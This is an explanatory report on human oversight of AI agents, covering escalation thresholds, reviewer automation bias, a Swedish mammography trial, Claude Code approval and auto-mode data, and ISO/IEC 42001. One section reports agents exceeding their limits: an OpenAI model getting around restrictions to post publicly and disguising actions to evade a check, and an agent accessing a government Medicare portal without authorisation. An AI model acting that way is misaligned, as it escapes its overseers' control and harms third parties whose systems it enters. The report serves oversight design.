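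*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends hiding the agent's answer until the reviewer has decided, and this has some experimental support. Bondi and colleagues tested it in 2022 with wildlife photographs that a model had deferred to people. They were more accurate when they knew that the model had deferred but did not see its answer. The experiment resembles escalation at a threshold, where the agent's answer is more likely than usual to be wrong.

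Reviewers who decide before seeing advice can still be influenced by it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an experiment in which medical experts assessed tissue samples, recorded an estimate and then saw an AI system's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they followed the advice and moved their estimate from one side of a 25% cut-off to the other. The change corrected a mistake 29 times and introduced one 38 times, so about 7% of all assessments went from right to wrong.

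We can't tell how much the order of advice matters by comparing that 7% with the much larger drop among Dratsch's radiologists, who saw the advice from the start. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the advice was correct, and the tasks were different.

By recording the reviewer's first answer, the refund company can also measure how often people reach the right decision without the agent's help. Comparing the first answer with the final one shows whether seeing the agent's decision makes reviewers more or less accurate. The extra step makes most sense for requests with low scores, where the agent's answer is least reliable.

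### Workload and time pressure

*Stuck on Suggestions* reports that the tissue experts accepted wrong advice at a rate of about 7% both with and without time pressure. However, their estimates appeared to be less accurate when they were hurried. These are descriptive figures from a reduced sample, so they are weak evidence that a tight deadline is harmless.

In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision took twice as long with the consequence view as with a short description, and volunteers rated the work much more demanding. At those speeds, 300 refund reviews would take about 2 hours 45 minutes instead of 1 hour 20. A company that gives reviewers the fuller view without lowering their quota is in effect asking them to skip some of it.

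Overloaded reviewers can distort the company's records as well. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners grant permissions to AI assistants, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving rather than growing trust. If the refund company counted every approval as proof that the agent was right, hurried approvals would make the agent look more accurate than it is, and the company might lower its threshold as a result.

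### Rare errors

People have less reason to expect an error after a run of correct outputs. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came between them. The second figure comes from only six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive. If it holds up, a single success undoes most of the alertness that a failure creates.

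A third of the tasks in this experiment had a silent error, and half of the proposed actions in the study by Hossain and colleagues were unsafe. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare, and recommend experiments that vary how often violations occur. Until someone runs these experiments with agents, a catch rate from a test with so many errors is probably too optimistic for a refund desk where errors are rare.

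A working threshold makes the reviewer's task easier by raising the share of errors among the cases they see. The improved refund agent makes 49 errors in 1,000 requests, so a person who reviewed everything would meet an error in about one case in 20. With a threshold of 0.96, the 300 escalated requests contain 42 errors, or one in seven. As long as the scores are calibrated, every escalated request has more than a 4% chance of being wrong, so the average share of errors among them stays above 4% however good the agent becomes.

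Action gates have no such lower limit. If the agent is right about 99.5% of refunds above $500, the employee who approves them sees one error in 200. A threshold also loses its advantage when scores barely separate failures from successes, as with the coding agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested, because reviewers then see almost the same mix of cases as under full review.

The person who checks a sample of the 700 requests that the agent kept has the hardest job, because those requests contain only seven errors. If the checker misses half of the errors in the sample, the company will estimate the error rate at 0.5% when it is really 1%, and will think its scores are better than they are.

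### Green's case against oversight policies

If people often miss errors, a rule that requires human review may do little except make a system look safe. Green (2021) makes this argument about the public sector in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, which examines 41 laws, guidelines and other documents. Twenty of them restrict decisions made solely by machines, fourteen emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

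Green argues that none of these approaches reliably protects people. He reads most of the evidence as showing that people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong, so they follow bad recommendations and override good ones. For example, judges in several parts of the United States often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which increased detention rates. Explanations can also increase people's trust in wrong recommendations.

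He also argues that ineffective oversight helps institutions avoid responsibility. If an agency promises that an employee will check the output, it can adopt a flawed algorithm that it should have repaired or rejected. When something goes wrong, the agency and its suppliers can blame the employee. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false facial recognition match, the suppliers and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

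Green finds a contradiction in the argument for human oversight. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing if it did not determine the sentence. The court upheld one sentence on the grounds that the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green replies that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so a score that changes none is pointless.

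Some evidence challenges Green's empirical claim. The survey of explainable AI studies found much less automation bias among experts doing their own work, and he himself cites an evaluation in which child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Oversight can also improve. After Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results from three tasks, participants fixed 51% of silent errors in the next three, up from 28%, although practice may explain some of the gain. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most controlled studies use artificial tasks and indirect measures, which weakens conclusions in either direction.

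Most of Green's evidence also comes from systems that advise a person on every case, whereas a threshold lets the agent decide most cases itself. Green accepts leaving decisions to an algorithm when they need little discretion and tests have shown the algorithm to be trustworthy. He adds that too much human involvement can make such decisions worse, as it would for the refund requests scored 0.94.

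These replies do not answer the point about responsibility. The refund company could keep a poor agent because "a person reviews the doubtful cases", then discipline the employee who approved a bad refund in 16 seconds. Better reviewers would approve fewer bad refunds, but the managers who chose the agent, threshold and quota would still escape blame.

Green proposes requiring evidence before an institution adopts the system. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and show experimentally that people can oversee it, testing laypeople first and then practitioners. The public or an elected body would review the agency's report, and monitoring would continue after approval. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) responds to the weakness of output review differently, by arguing for closer human supervision while agents work. The coding experiment gives some reason to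 doubt that closer supervision would work, because participants could question the agent and test its code throughout but still missed most silent errors.

### Checklists and empirical tests

In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) consider how an auditor could tell whether oversight works. Their main example is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires that people who oversee high-risk systems be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its outputs and stop it.

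A checklist would turn these requirements into items such as whether the overseer has received training, knows about overtrust and has a stop button. Checklists are cheap and auditors already use them, but an organisation could tick every box without catching any errors. Participants in the coding experiment would have done well on such a list, since they knew the checks were incomplete, could change the code and usually did some checking of their own.

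An empirical test measures performance directly. Overseers monitor the system for a set period while testers record whether they detect faulty outputs, step in when necessary and override the decisions that need overriding. Testers can also compare several designs, as Hossain and colleagues did with their four interfaces. These tests require expertise in psychology and experimental methods, and results from one workplace may not apply to another. It is unclear how often an organisation should repeat the test after a software update or a change of staff.

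Some requirements have no agreed right answer to test against. Fairness, for instance, has several definitions that a system cannot satisfy all at once. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any form of oversight could count as compliant, and an organisation could justify its choice afterwards as the best available. Small businesses would find it especially hard to know whether they comply.

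They suggest combining the two approaches, for example by running an empirical test when a checklist gives unclear results. That trigger seems too narrow, because a checklist can also give a clear but wrong result. Testing reviewers wherever missed errors are expensive would be safer, and for simple decisions it need not cost much. The refund company could slip 100 requests with known answers into its reviewers' queue for $400, the cost of four wrong refunds.

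## What records from deployed systems show

An organisation that lets an agent act alone rarely learns which of the agent's unreviewed decisions were wrong. Breast screening is unusual because doctors usually diagnose a missed cancer later and can trace it back to the scan.

### Mammography screening in Sweden

In standard screening in Sweden, two radiologists read each mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether an AI risk score could be used to choose which mammograms needed two readers. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 53,043 women to AI-supported screening and 52,872 to standard double reading, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. A program called Transpara scored each mammogram in the AI group from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to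 9 and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The radiologists also used the program's output as a reading aid.

*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a review of AI in breast screening, reports that about 90% of examinations went to a single reader. That works out at 1.1 readings per examination instead of 2, or 45% fewer. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports almost the same reduction, 44.2%. The same review gives detection rates of 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without, a ratio of 1.29 (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.51), with no significant rise in false positives.

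*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026), the latest publication from the trial, covers interval cancers, which screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. They are the nearest equivalent to missed errors, although some will have been too small to see at screening. According to HealthDay (2026), the rates were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support (about 82 women) and 1.76 without it (about 93).

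That 12% difference was not statistically significant, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. The trial showed, as it was designed to, that AI-supported screening was not worse than double reading by more than a set margin. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening found, was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% with double reading. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups, according to epocrates.

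Radiologists did a little over half the usual reading and found more cancers. The routing alone is unlikely to explain the increase, because removing second readings gives radiologists fewer chances to find a cancer. The program's help during reading, or the warning that a scan had scored 10, is a more likely reason. The trial tested the routing, help and warnings together, so its results do not isolate the effect of routing. It also did not compare a cut-off of 10 with a lower one.

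Transpara's score also differs from an agent's confidence because it ranks examinations by the risk of cancer, not by the chance that a decision is right. With any ordinary confidence threshold, an agent 99% sure it could see a tumour would not escalate the case, but under MASAI's rule, two radiologists read the most suspicious scans.

More importantly, a person read every scan in MASAI. To copy that design, the refund company would need one employee to check all 1,000 requests and a second to check the riskiest 100. That takes 1,100 reviews a day, while a threshold of 0.96 requires 300.

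The study of Transpara versions, which applied the program to past examinations in Norway, suggests that the single reader found cancers the program had scored below 10. The version used in MASAI gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found. Screening would have missed the rest, about one in eight, if nobody had read the lower-scoring scans. Only 45.0% of interval cancers had scored 10.

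A newer version of the software gave 93.5% of the cancers found at screening a score of 10, but did no better on interval cancers. A cut-off of 10 therefore selects different cases after a software update, and a hospital that keeps this cut-off needs to test it again.

Routine screening in Germany showed a similar gain in detection. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* gives detection rates of 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, in a study of 463,094 women. The share of women called back for further tests hardly changed. The study did not assign women to the two groups at random, so differences between the groups may account for some of the gain.

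### Prescribing alerts

Hospital prescribing software interrupts far more often. It warns a doctor who orders a drug that may interact with another, exceeds the usual dose or conflicts with a recorded allergy. Clinicians override most of these alerts. Many overrides are sensible, such as when the patient has taken the two drugs together for years. But an important alert looks much like the others, so a doctor who has dismissed forty that morning may dismiss it too.

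These alerts resemble broad action gates because the software responds to the type of order and has little information about whether this doctor has made a mistake with this patient. MASAI's score selected about a tenth of the scans for extra attention and left the rest with one reader.

An override rate does not show how much harm the overrides do. Suppose a hospital logs 1,000 alerts, 20 of which point to a real danger, and its doctors override 950. The other 50 might include all 20 of the real dangers or none of them. Someone would have to review the overridden alerts to find out.

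### How often people approve an agent's requests

Coding agents now generate similar records. Anthropic's Claude Code originally asked users for approval by default before it ran commands or changed files. Users accepted 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Anthropic does not say whether it calculated both figures the same way, so the rise may not be a trend.

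A high approval rate can mean that the agent proposes sensible actions or that people approve them without looking. The refund company could tell which only if it knew how many errors its reviewers were receiving. A threshold of 0.96 sends them 300 requests, 42 of them wrong. An approval rate of 97% would be far too high there, because reviewers would reject only nine requests and let at least 33 errors through. The same rate would be too low for an action gate on refunds that the agent gets right 99.5% of the time. Reviewers would reject 30 of every 1,000 requests, at least 25 of them correct, since only five would be errors.

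Users were much more critical when Claude Code showed them a plan for a whole piece of work, rejecting 39% of plans. A rejection doesn't necessarily mean the plan contained an error, since the user may prefer another approach. Still, the contrast suggests that people engage when requests are less frequent and large enough to be worth thinking about.

Anthropic also tested reviewers directly. It hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%). Anthropic then ran the same commands through auto mode, in which a second AI model, the classifier, checks proposed actions and blocks the risky ones. The published totals give this breakdown:

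| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

Auto mode blocked 89% of the commands. If people had reviewed only the 116 commands it let through, they would have caught six more, raising the total to just under 90%.

Anthropic's testers did far worse than the volunteers in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, even those who saw only a short description. But half of the actions in that experiment were unsafe, while the testers saw one dangerous command among many harmless ones. The share of dangerous commands the testers refused also fell, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. This supports the concern that people stop looking when violations are rare.

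However, the testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than a programmer whose database is at risk. A high block rate is also hard to interpret without the false alarm rate. Anthropic's earlier article reports that the version it described blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 tool calls by its employees.

Records from real sessions suggest the same conclusion but are harder to interpret. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have given the agent different work. The figures also exclude sessions the safety systems did not flag.

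All of these results come from Anthropic, which sells the product. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a commentary on Anthropic's article, Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval requests don't make people safer, but asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims. He also points out that 11% of the dangerous commands got past auto mode. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

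### Automatic approval and interruptions

Many users had stopped approving individual actions before Anthropic changed the default. In June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission requests switched off.

Users let agents act without approving each action more often as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping, typically about 45 seconds.

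Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action beforehand and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users watch the work and step in when something goes wrong. This is usually called moving from "in the loop" to "on the loop". The explanation is plausible, but experienced users may also be giving the agent harder tasks that need more correction. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%), so an interruption does not always mean that someone caught an error.

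The records also don't include errors that a watching user failed to notice. Programmers can at least run the code afterwards to see whether it works. Anthropic warns that the change may be slower or look different in fields where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it.

Anthropic also examined 998,481 tool calls by agents that its customers had built. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. The share was 87% on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. A model made these judgments from the text around each call. It sometimes detected a person where there was none, so Anthropic treats these figures as upper limits. However, some customers may have people check the results later, outside the records Anthropic can see.

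Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible, so an action gate on irreversible steps would interrupt people far less often than a request before every command. Nearly half of the calls were for programming. A refund agent would have a different mix, since a payment is hard to recover once the customer has it.

### How often agents stop to ask

Claude Code also stops on its own to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it, according to the study of agent autonomy. These figures come from about 500,000 sessions. A separate sample of 500,000 completed turns shows why the agent stopped:

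| Reason for stopping | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To collect diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before an action | 11% |

Few of these stops resemble escalation at a threshold. An agent can stop so the user can choose between two approaches, even when it has high confidence in both. It can also stop because it lacks a password, even when the next step is certain. Anthropic reports no confidence scores for these stops, so nobody can use the figures to set or check a threshold.

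A well-calibrated agent would ask more often on harder tasks, and Anthropic says that this pattern suggests some calibration. But Anthropic also cautions that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. To judge that, an analyst would need to know how often the agent should have asked and didn't. A usage log also wouldn't distinguish redundant questions, like those in PersonaCUABench, from other stops.

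When the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, the agent normally looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. This escalation rule counts blocked actions, so it can bring in a person even if the agent remains confident.

### Two agents that went beyond their instructions

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes problems with an internal model designed to work alone for long periods. In one test, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions asked participants to submit results publicly on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions meant to keep it off outside sites, a point at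 which earlier models had given up, and then followed the contest's instructions.

OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already copied the method into their own entries. A reviewer who looked at the post afterwards could not have undone the copying.

In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. When an automatic check blocked it, the model disguised what it was doing to get past the check. OpenAI concluded that checking single actions was not enough, because each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would approve. It paused the model and built a monitor that follows the whole sequence and can stop the work and ask the user to review it.

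The company then replayed a small set of the earlier situations. It reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and missed only low-severity ones. It gives no counts, and the model may not have repeated its earlier behaviour in the replays, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

The second incident affected the Australian government in June 2026. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. Someone had asked an internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. On 19 June, after failing to get non-public data from one government institute, the agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. It retrieved both public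 and non-public data.

OpenAI told the government it had found no evidence of access to patient records. In a statement quoted in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), it said its models "took actions we did not intend" while trying to look up answers. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said an investigation would also examine why government systems had not detected the access.

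OpenAI took almost eight weeks to notice the incident, which it found on 11 August while reviewing the activity of models in training, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). It emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, using an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and staff first saw the message about a day and a half later. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email was sent.

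OpenAI has since told a parliamentary committee that it monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unexpected internet contact. It said this change allowed it to report another unauthorised access, to a New South Wales government database, within 48 hours. In November, the federal government said it would require AI companies to report such incidents immediately.

Neither incident shows how often agents take unauthorised actions. OpenAI reviewed billions of evaluation and training runs, according to Information Age, but a search that large can miss cases, and most of those runs may have given the agent no opportunity to do anything similar.

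### Confidence and authority

Neither OpenAI's account of the long-running model nor the published timeline of the Medicare incident includes confidence scores, so it is impossible to tell whether an escalation threshold would have stopped either agent. Even an accurate score could have been the wrong thing to check.

A confidence score estimates how likely the agent is to complete a task correctly. Whether the agent has the authority to do the task depends on what the people responsible have allowed. Suppose a customer asks the refund agent for another customer's address to forward a parcel. The agent may be 99% sure it has the right address, but it still has no permission to give it out, and more evidence about the address would not change that.

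A higher threshold would not help either. If the company raised it from 0.96 to 0.99, the agent would escalate more of the forbidden actions it might fail to complete, but it would still carry out the ones it was most confident it could complete. A more capable agent would carry out more forbidden actions because it would be that confident about more of them.

One could instead define a correct decision as one that the responsible person would approve. The score would then cover permission as well as success, and a threshold could in principle stop unauthorised actions. But the agent would have to judge what people have allowed, which is difficult. In an early test, Anthropic's classifier, which checks whether the user authorised an action, let through 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude Code had exceeded what the user allowed.

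In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not clearly agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The sample is small, at about nine actions (17% of 52). A score for permission would also miss any rule the agent had not been given, as in the runs where Huang and colleagues withheld the constraints.

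### Whether an action gate would have applied

An action gate on publishing anything outside the company would have covered the GitHub post. Such a rule is easy to write and applies regardless of how confident the model is or which of the two sets of instructions it follows. But OpenAI had already forbidden the post and restricted the model's access to outside sites, and the model got around the restriction, so it might also have got around a gate in the same environment. A gate would have been more reliable if publishing had required a password held only by a separate program that waited for a person's approval.

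The Medicare case is harder to cover. A research agent constantly visits public websites, so requiring approval for every visit would overwhelm its reviewers. A gate on non-public data would have applied to the files the agent retrieved, but a program would have had to detect that they were not public, even though they were on a site meant to provide statistics to the public.

The earlier failure to get the data might have been a better trigger. If an agent had to stop and consult someone whenever a data owner turned it down, a person could have stepped in before it moved on to the portal. Claude Code's rule of three blocks in a row is similar, but it counts only refusals by Anthropic's own classifier, not those from outside websites.

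Even a quick escalation would have been of limited use, because no OpenAI employee could authorise access to the Australian government's files. A reviewer could only have refused or asked the agency for permission. An outright ban suits such actions better. Anthropic's classifier is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to outside parties, although users can still leave auto mode or run the command themselves. The refund company could likewise record who may authorise each type of action and block those that nobody on its staff may approve.

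## What ISO/IEC 42001 requires of human oversight

An organisation can conform to ISO/IEC 42001 without a person checking any of its AI agent's decisions. None of the standard's 38 controls names human oversight, and the full text published by the Bureau of Indian Standards does not contain the word "threshold". Human reviewers appear only in the guidance, as one option. The binding clauses cover risk, records and measurement, and a company has to set its escalation threshold under those clauses.

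### Where the standard mentions human oversight

Annex A lists controls under nine headings, from AI policy to relations with suppliers and customers. Some, such as A.3.2 on roles and A.4.6 on staff and their skills, concern people, but none requires anyone to oversee an AI system's decisions. A guide or brochure that cites a numbered "human oversight" control is therefore wrong. A.10.4, for instance, covers customers' expectations and needs, not human oversight.

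The phrase "human oversight" occurs only in Annex B, which explains how to carry out the controls. Seven of its clauses use it.

| Guidance | Subject of the control | What the guidance covers |
|---|---|---|
| B.3.2 | Roles and responsibilities | Oversight as one of twelve areas that can need a defined role |
| B.4.6 | Human resources | Oversight staff among the people a system can need |
| B.5.3 | Records of impact assessments | Oversight processes and tools available to avoid harm |
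| B.6.1.3 | Design and development | Oversight requirements, especially if the system can affect people |
| B.8.2 | Information for users | The need for oversight, and how and when to override the system |
| B.9.3 | Objectives for responsible use | Human reviewers, their authority and their training |
| B.9.4 | Intended use | Resources for applying oversight where it is required |

B.9.3, the most detailed, recommends that an organisation decide which stages of a system's life cycle should include objectives for "meaningful human oversight". Such oversight can include having people check the system's outputs and giving them authority to override its decisions. It can also include monitoring accuracy, reporting concerns about outputs, and considering whether automated decision-making is appropriate.

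B.9.3 does not specify whether a reviewer must act before a decision takes effect. One company might hold the $620 refund for the coffee machine until an employee approves it. Another might pay it immediately and have an employee review the day's refunds the next morning. Both have reviewers who can override the agent, but the second company may not recover the money if its reviewer rejects the refund.

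The people who carry out oversight should be trained and should understand the system's documentation and their own duties. B.9.3 makes no recommendation about their workload or the time they need for each case. The standard does not mention automation bias, although Annex C lists complacency about mature technology as a source of risk.

The "required approvals" in B.9.2 concern whether the organisation may use a particular AI system, not whether an agent may carry out a particular action, such as a payment.

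The standard covers AI agents because they are AI systems, although the word "agent" does not occur in it. The term "confidence rates" appears once, in B.6.2.6, as an example of a technical performance criterion. The standard does not define the term or discuss calibration.

The guidance comes closest to an escalation rule in B.6.2.4, on testing. An organisation should document any acceptable reasons why a system might miss its minimum performance, such as poor image resolution, along with mechanisms for dealing with the result. For the refund company, such a mechanism could be sending every claim with a blurred photograph to an employee, or asking the customer for a better photograph without involving an employee.

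### How binding the guidance is

An organisation does not have to follow the guidance in Annex B, even though ISO/IEC label the annex "normative", a term they normally use for the parts of a standard that contain its provisions rather than background information. Under B.1, the annex's opening clause, an organisation can extend or modify the guidance, or carry out a control in its own way. It does not have to record or justify which guidance it used or left out.

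The binding requirement, in clause 6.1.3, is that an organisation consider Annex B when it works out how to implement its controls. The refund company must therefore consider the guidance on human reviewers, but it can decide against having any without giving a written reason. If it drops the whole control on objectives for responsible use, A.9.3, it must justify that in its statement of applicability.

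A supplier's instructions can make human review mandatory. Control A.9.4 requires an organisation to use an AI system according to its intended uses and accompanying documentation. If the instructions for the refund agent require a person to approve every payment above $500, a company that has included A.9.4 among its controls must have someone approve those payments. A supplier can therefore make its customers more likely to keep a person involved by writing a precise rule into the documentation.

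Laws and contracts can have the same effect. Clause 4.2 requires an organisation to identify the requirements of its customers, regulators and other interested parties, and to decide which of them it will address through its management system. Its AI policy must include a commitment to meet applicable requirements. If a retailer's contract with a payment company requires human approval of large refunds, the retailer cannot treat that approval as optional.

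### Choosing the threshold

Take the refund company with the improved agent, which makes 49 errors in 1,000 requests and has calibrated scores of 0.99, 0.94 and 0.70. Clause 6.1.1 requires the company to establish criteria for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, but leaves their content open. Three possible criteria lead to very different amounts of review, assuming that the reviewer never errs:

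| Company's risk criterion | Requests escalated per day | Missed errors | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest total cost of reviews and errors | 300 | 7 | $1,900 |
| At most 2% of unreviewed decisions wrong | 125 | 17 or 18 | $2,250 |
| At most 5% of unreviewed decisions wrong | 0 | 49 | $4,900 |

Each criterion separates acceptable from unacceptable risks, as 6.1.1 requires. Under the third criterion, the company needs no reviewers, because the agent's overall error rate of 4.9% is already within the limit.

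Clause 6.1.2 makes a lax criterion somewhat harder to justify. The company's risk assessment must consider the consequences for individuals and societies as well as for the company. Where applicable, it must also assess the realistic likelihood of each risk, using a process that can give consistent, valid and comparable results when repeated. A company that has never checked an unreviewed refund would struggle to defend a likelihood of 5%.

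Including customers' losses could change the threshold considerably. The company counts a wrong decision as a $100 loss, but a customer whose valid claim for the coffee machine fails loses $620. Adding that loss to the company's own would bring the cost of the error to $720 and raise the threshold for this refund from 0.96 to about 0.994. The standard requires the company to assess the customer's loss, but the company can choose whether to include it in the calculation.

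Clause 6.1.4 also requires the company to carry out an AI system impact assessment, which covers how the agent's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and societies. The company must document the result and consider it in its risk assessment. The guidance in B.5.4 recommends considering groups with particular protection needs, such as children and elderly people, and lists financial consequences among the possible areas of impact.

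An impact assessment could reveal a problem that the cost calculation misses. For example, the agent might give lower scores to claims written by people less fluent in the company's language, who would then wait until morning for a reviewer while other customers received their money at once. The company decides how thoroughly to look for such differences, because the standard does not prescribe a method or a minimum number of cases.

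The next step is risk treatment, in which the company decides what to do about each risk. Under 6.1.3, it must determine which controls it needs, check them against Annex A to make sure it has omitted nothing necessary, and add its own where Annex A falls short. It could list "escalate every decision scored below 0.96" as an additional control. It could also treat the threshold as its way of carrying out A.9.2, which requires documented processes for responsible use.

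That choice affects what an outsider learns from the statement of applicability. If the threshold is a separate control, it has its own entry and justification, but if it is part of A.9.2, the entry might name only "processes for responsible use". A note in the standard requires the statement to reflect all the measures that address identified risks, so leaving the threshold out would be hard to defend. The statement doesn't have to give the threshold's value, however, so a buyer who wants the number would need to ask for the procedure as well.

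Designated managers must approve the treatment plan and accept the residual risk, which is the risk that remains once the controls are in place. With a threshold of 0.96, that is about seven missed errors a day, plus the errors that reviewers approve. This partly answers Green's objection that human oversight lets institutions blame the last employee in the process, since a manager has accepted the risk in advance. The answer would be stronger if the standard required the manager to see a numerical estimate, but a manager can also approve a plan that rates the residual risk as "low".

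### Putting the threshold into practice

Clause 8.1 requires an organisation to establish criteria for its processes and to control the processes according to those criteria. The standard does not require an escalation threshold, but once the company has adopted 0.96 as a criterion, it must make sure that the agent escalates decisions below that value.

If the agent wrongly pays a claim scored 0.93 without review, skipping the review breaks the escalation rule. The company then has a nonconformity, which is a failure to fulfil a requirement. Clause 10.2 requires it to react, deal with the consequences and evaluate whether it needs to remove the cause. If the agent wrongly pays a claim scored 0.99, the customer still gets money the company did not owe, but the agent has followed the rule as written.

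This gives companies a reason to write vague rules. A procedure that requires escalation of "doubtful cases" is much harder to break than one that specifies a threshold of 0.96. The ISO/IEC ban on vague requirements applies to the people who draft standards, not to a company's internal procedures. A company that sets an exact threshold therefore risks more audit findings than one that doesn't, even though its rule is better.

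The company must control planned changes and review the consequences of unintended ones. Lowering the threshold from 0.96 to 0.86 would raise the share of unreviewed decisions from 70% to 90%. Clause 8.2 requires a new risk assessment when significant changes are proposed or occur, and under B.5.2 a significant change in the level of automation can call for an impact assessment. The company decides which changes are significant, so it would be sensible to define them in advance, for instance as any change that removes more than 50 daily reviews.

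An unintended change is harder to spot. If the supplier's model update makes the scores too high, more errors clear the threshold even though the company's written rule hasn't changed. Clause 8.1 also requires control over products and services from outside the organisation, and A.10.3 requires a process for checking that suppliers' products fit the organisation's approach to responsible AI. The refund company could use these requirements to demand notice of every model update, then recheck calibration before relying on the new scores.

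Clause 7.2, on competence, covers the reviewers. An organisation must determine what competence people need if their work affects its AI performance, which includes the results it achieves by using AI systems. It must make sure that they are competent on the basis of education, training or experience, and keep evidence, which for a refund reviewer might be a certificate from a two-hour course.

Such a certificate is weak evidence that the reviewer catches errors, since wrong suggestions misled even the very experienced radiologists whom Dratsch and colleagues tested. Clause 7.2 requires an organisation, where applicable, to evaluate the effectiveness of any training or other action it takes to build competence. A company could do this by measuring how many planted errors each reviewer catches before and after the course. It could also use a questionnaire about whether staff found the course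 useful, which would not measure their accuracy.

Clause 7.1 requires the company to provide the resources its management system needs, but sets no staffing level. The company therefore has to work out whether three employees can handle 300 reviews a day without rushing.

### Measuring the results

Clause 9.1 requires an organisation to determine what it needs to monitor and measure, how and when. The methods must, as applicable, ensure valid results, and the organisation must keep evidence of those results. Clause 8.1 also requires it to monitor the effectiveness of its controls. Neither clause mentions the missed-error rate, reviewer accuracy or calibration.

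The wording of the company's goal largely determines what it has to measure. The standard defines effectiveness as the extent to which an organisation carries out its planned activities and achieves its planned results. If the planned result is "no more than 1% of unreviewed decisions are wrong", the company needs to check a sample of unreviewed refunds. If it is "the agent escalates all decisions scored below 0.96", a report from the software is enough. The company could meet the second goal even if the agent approved forged receipts with scores of 0.96 or higher.

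Clause 6.2 requires AI objectives to be measurable "if practicable", but both goals are measurable, so the clause doesn't determine which one to choose. An organisation that wants its management system to address errors should therefore include an error rate in its objectives. Anyone comparing two certified suppliers could learn more from their objectives than from their certificates.

Control A.6.2.6 also requires an organisation to define and document the elements needed to run an AI system, including at least system and performance monitoring, repairs, updates and support. The guidance suggests success rates and error rates as possible criteria. It recommends setting acceptable values for each measure, based on expert advice and what people expect from existing methods without AI. The refund company could start from the error rate of the employees who decided refunds before it bought the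 agent.

The guidance also warns that a system's performance can change when its input data changes during use, even if the system does not learn from that data. Monitoring can then show when the system needs retraining. For a threshold, the equivalent would often be to recalibrate the scores with recent cases.

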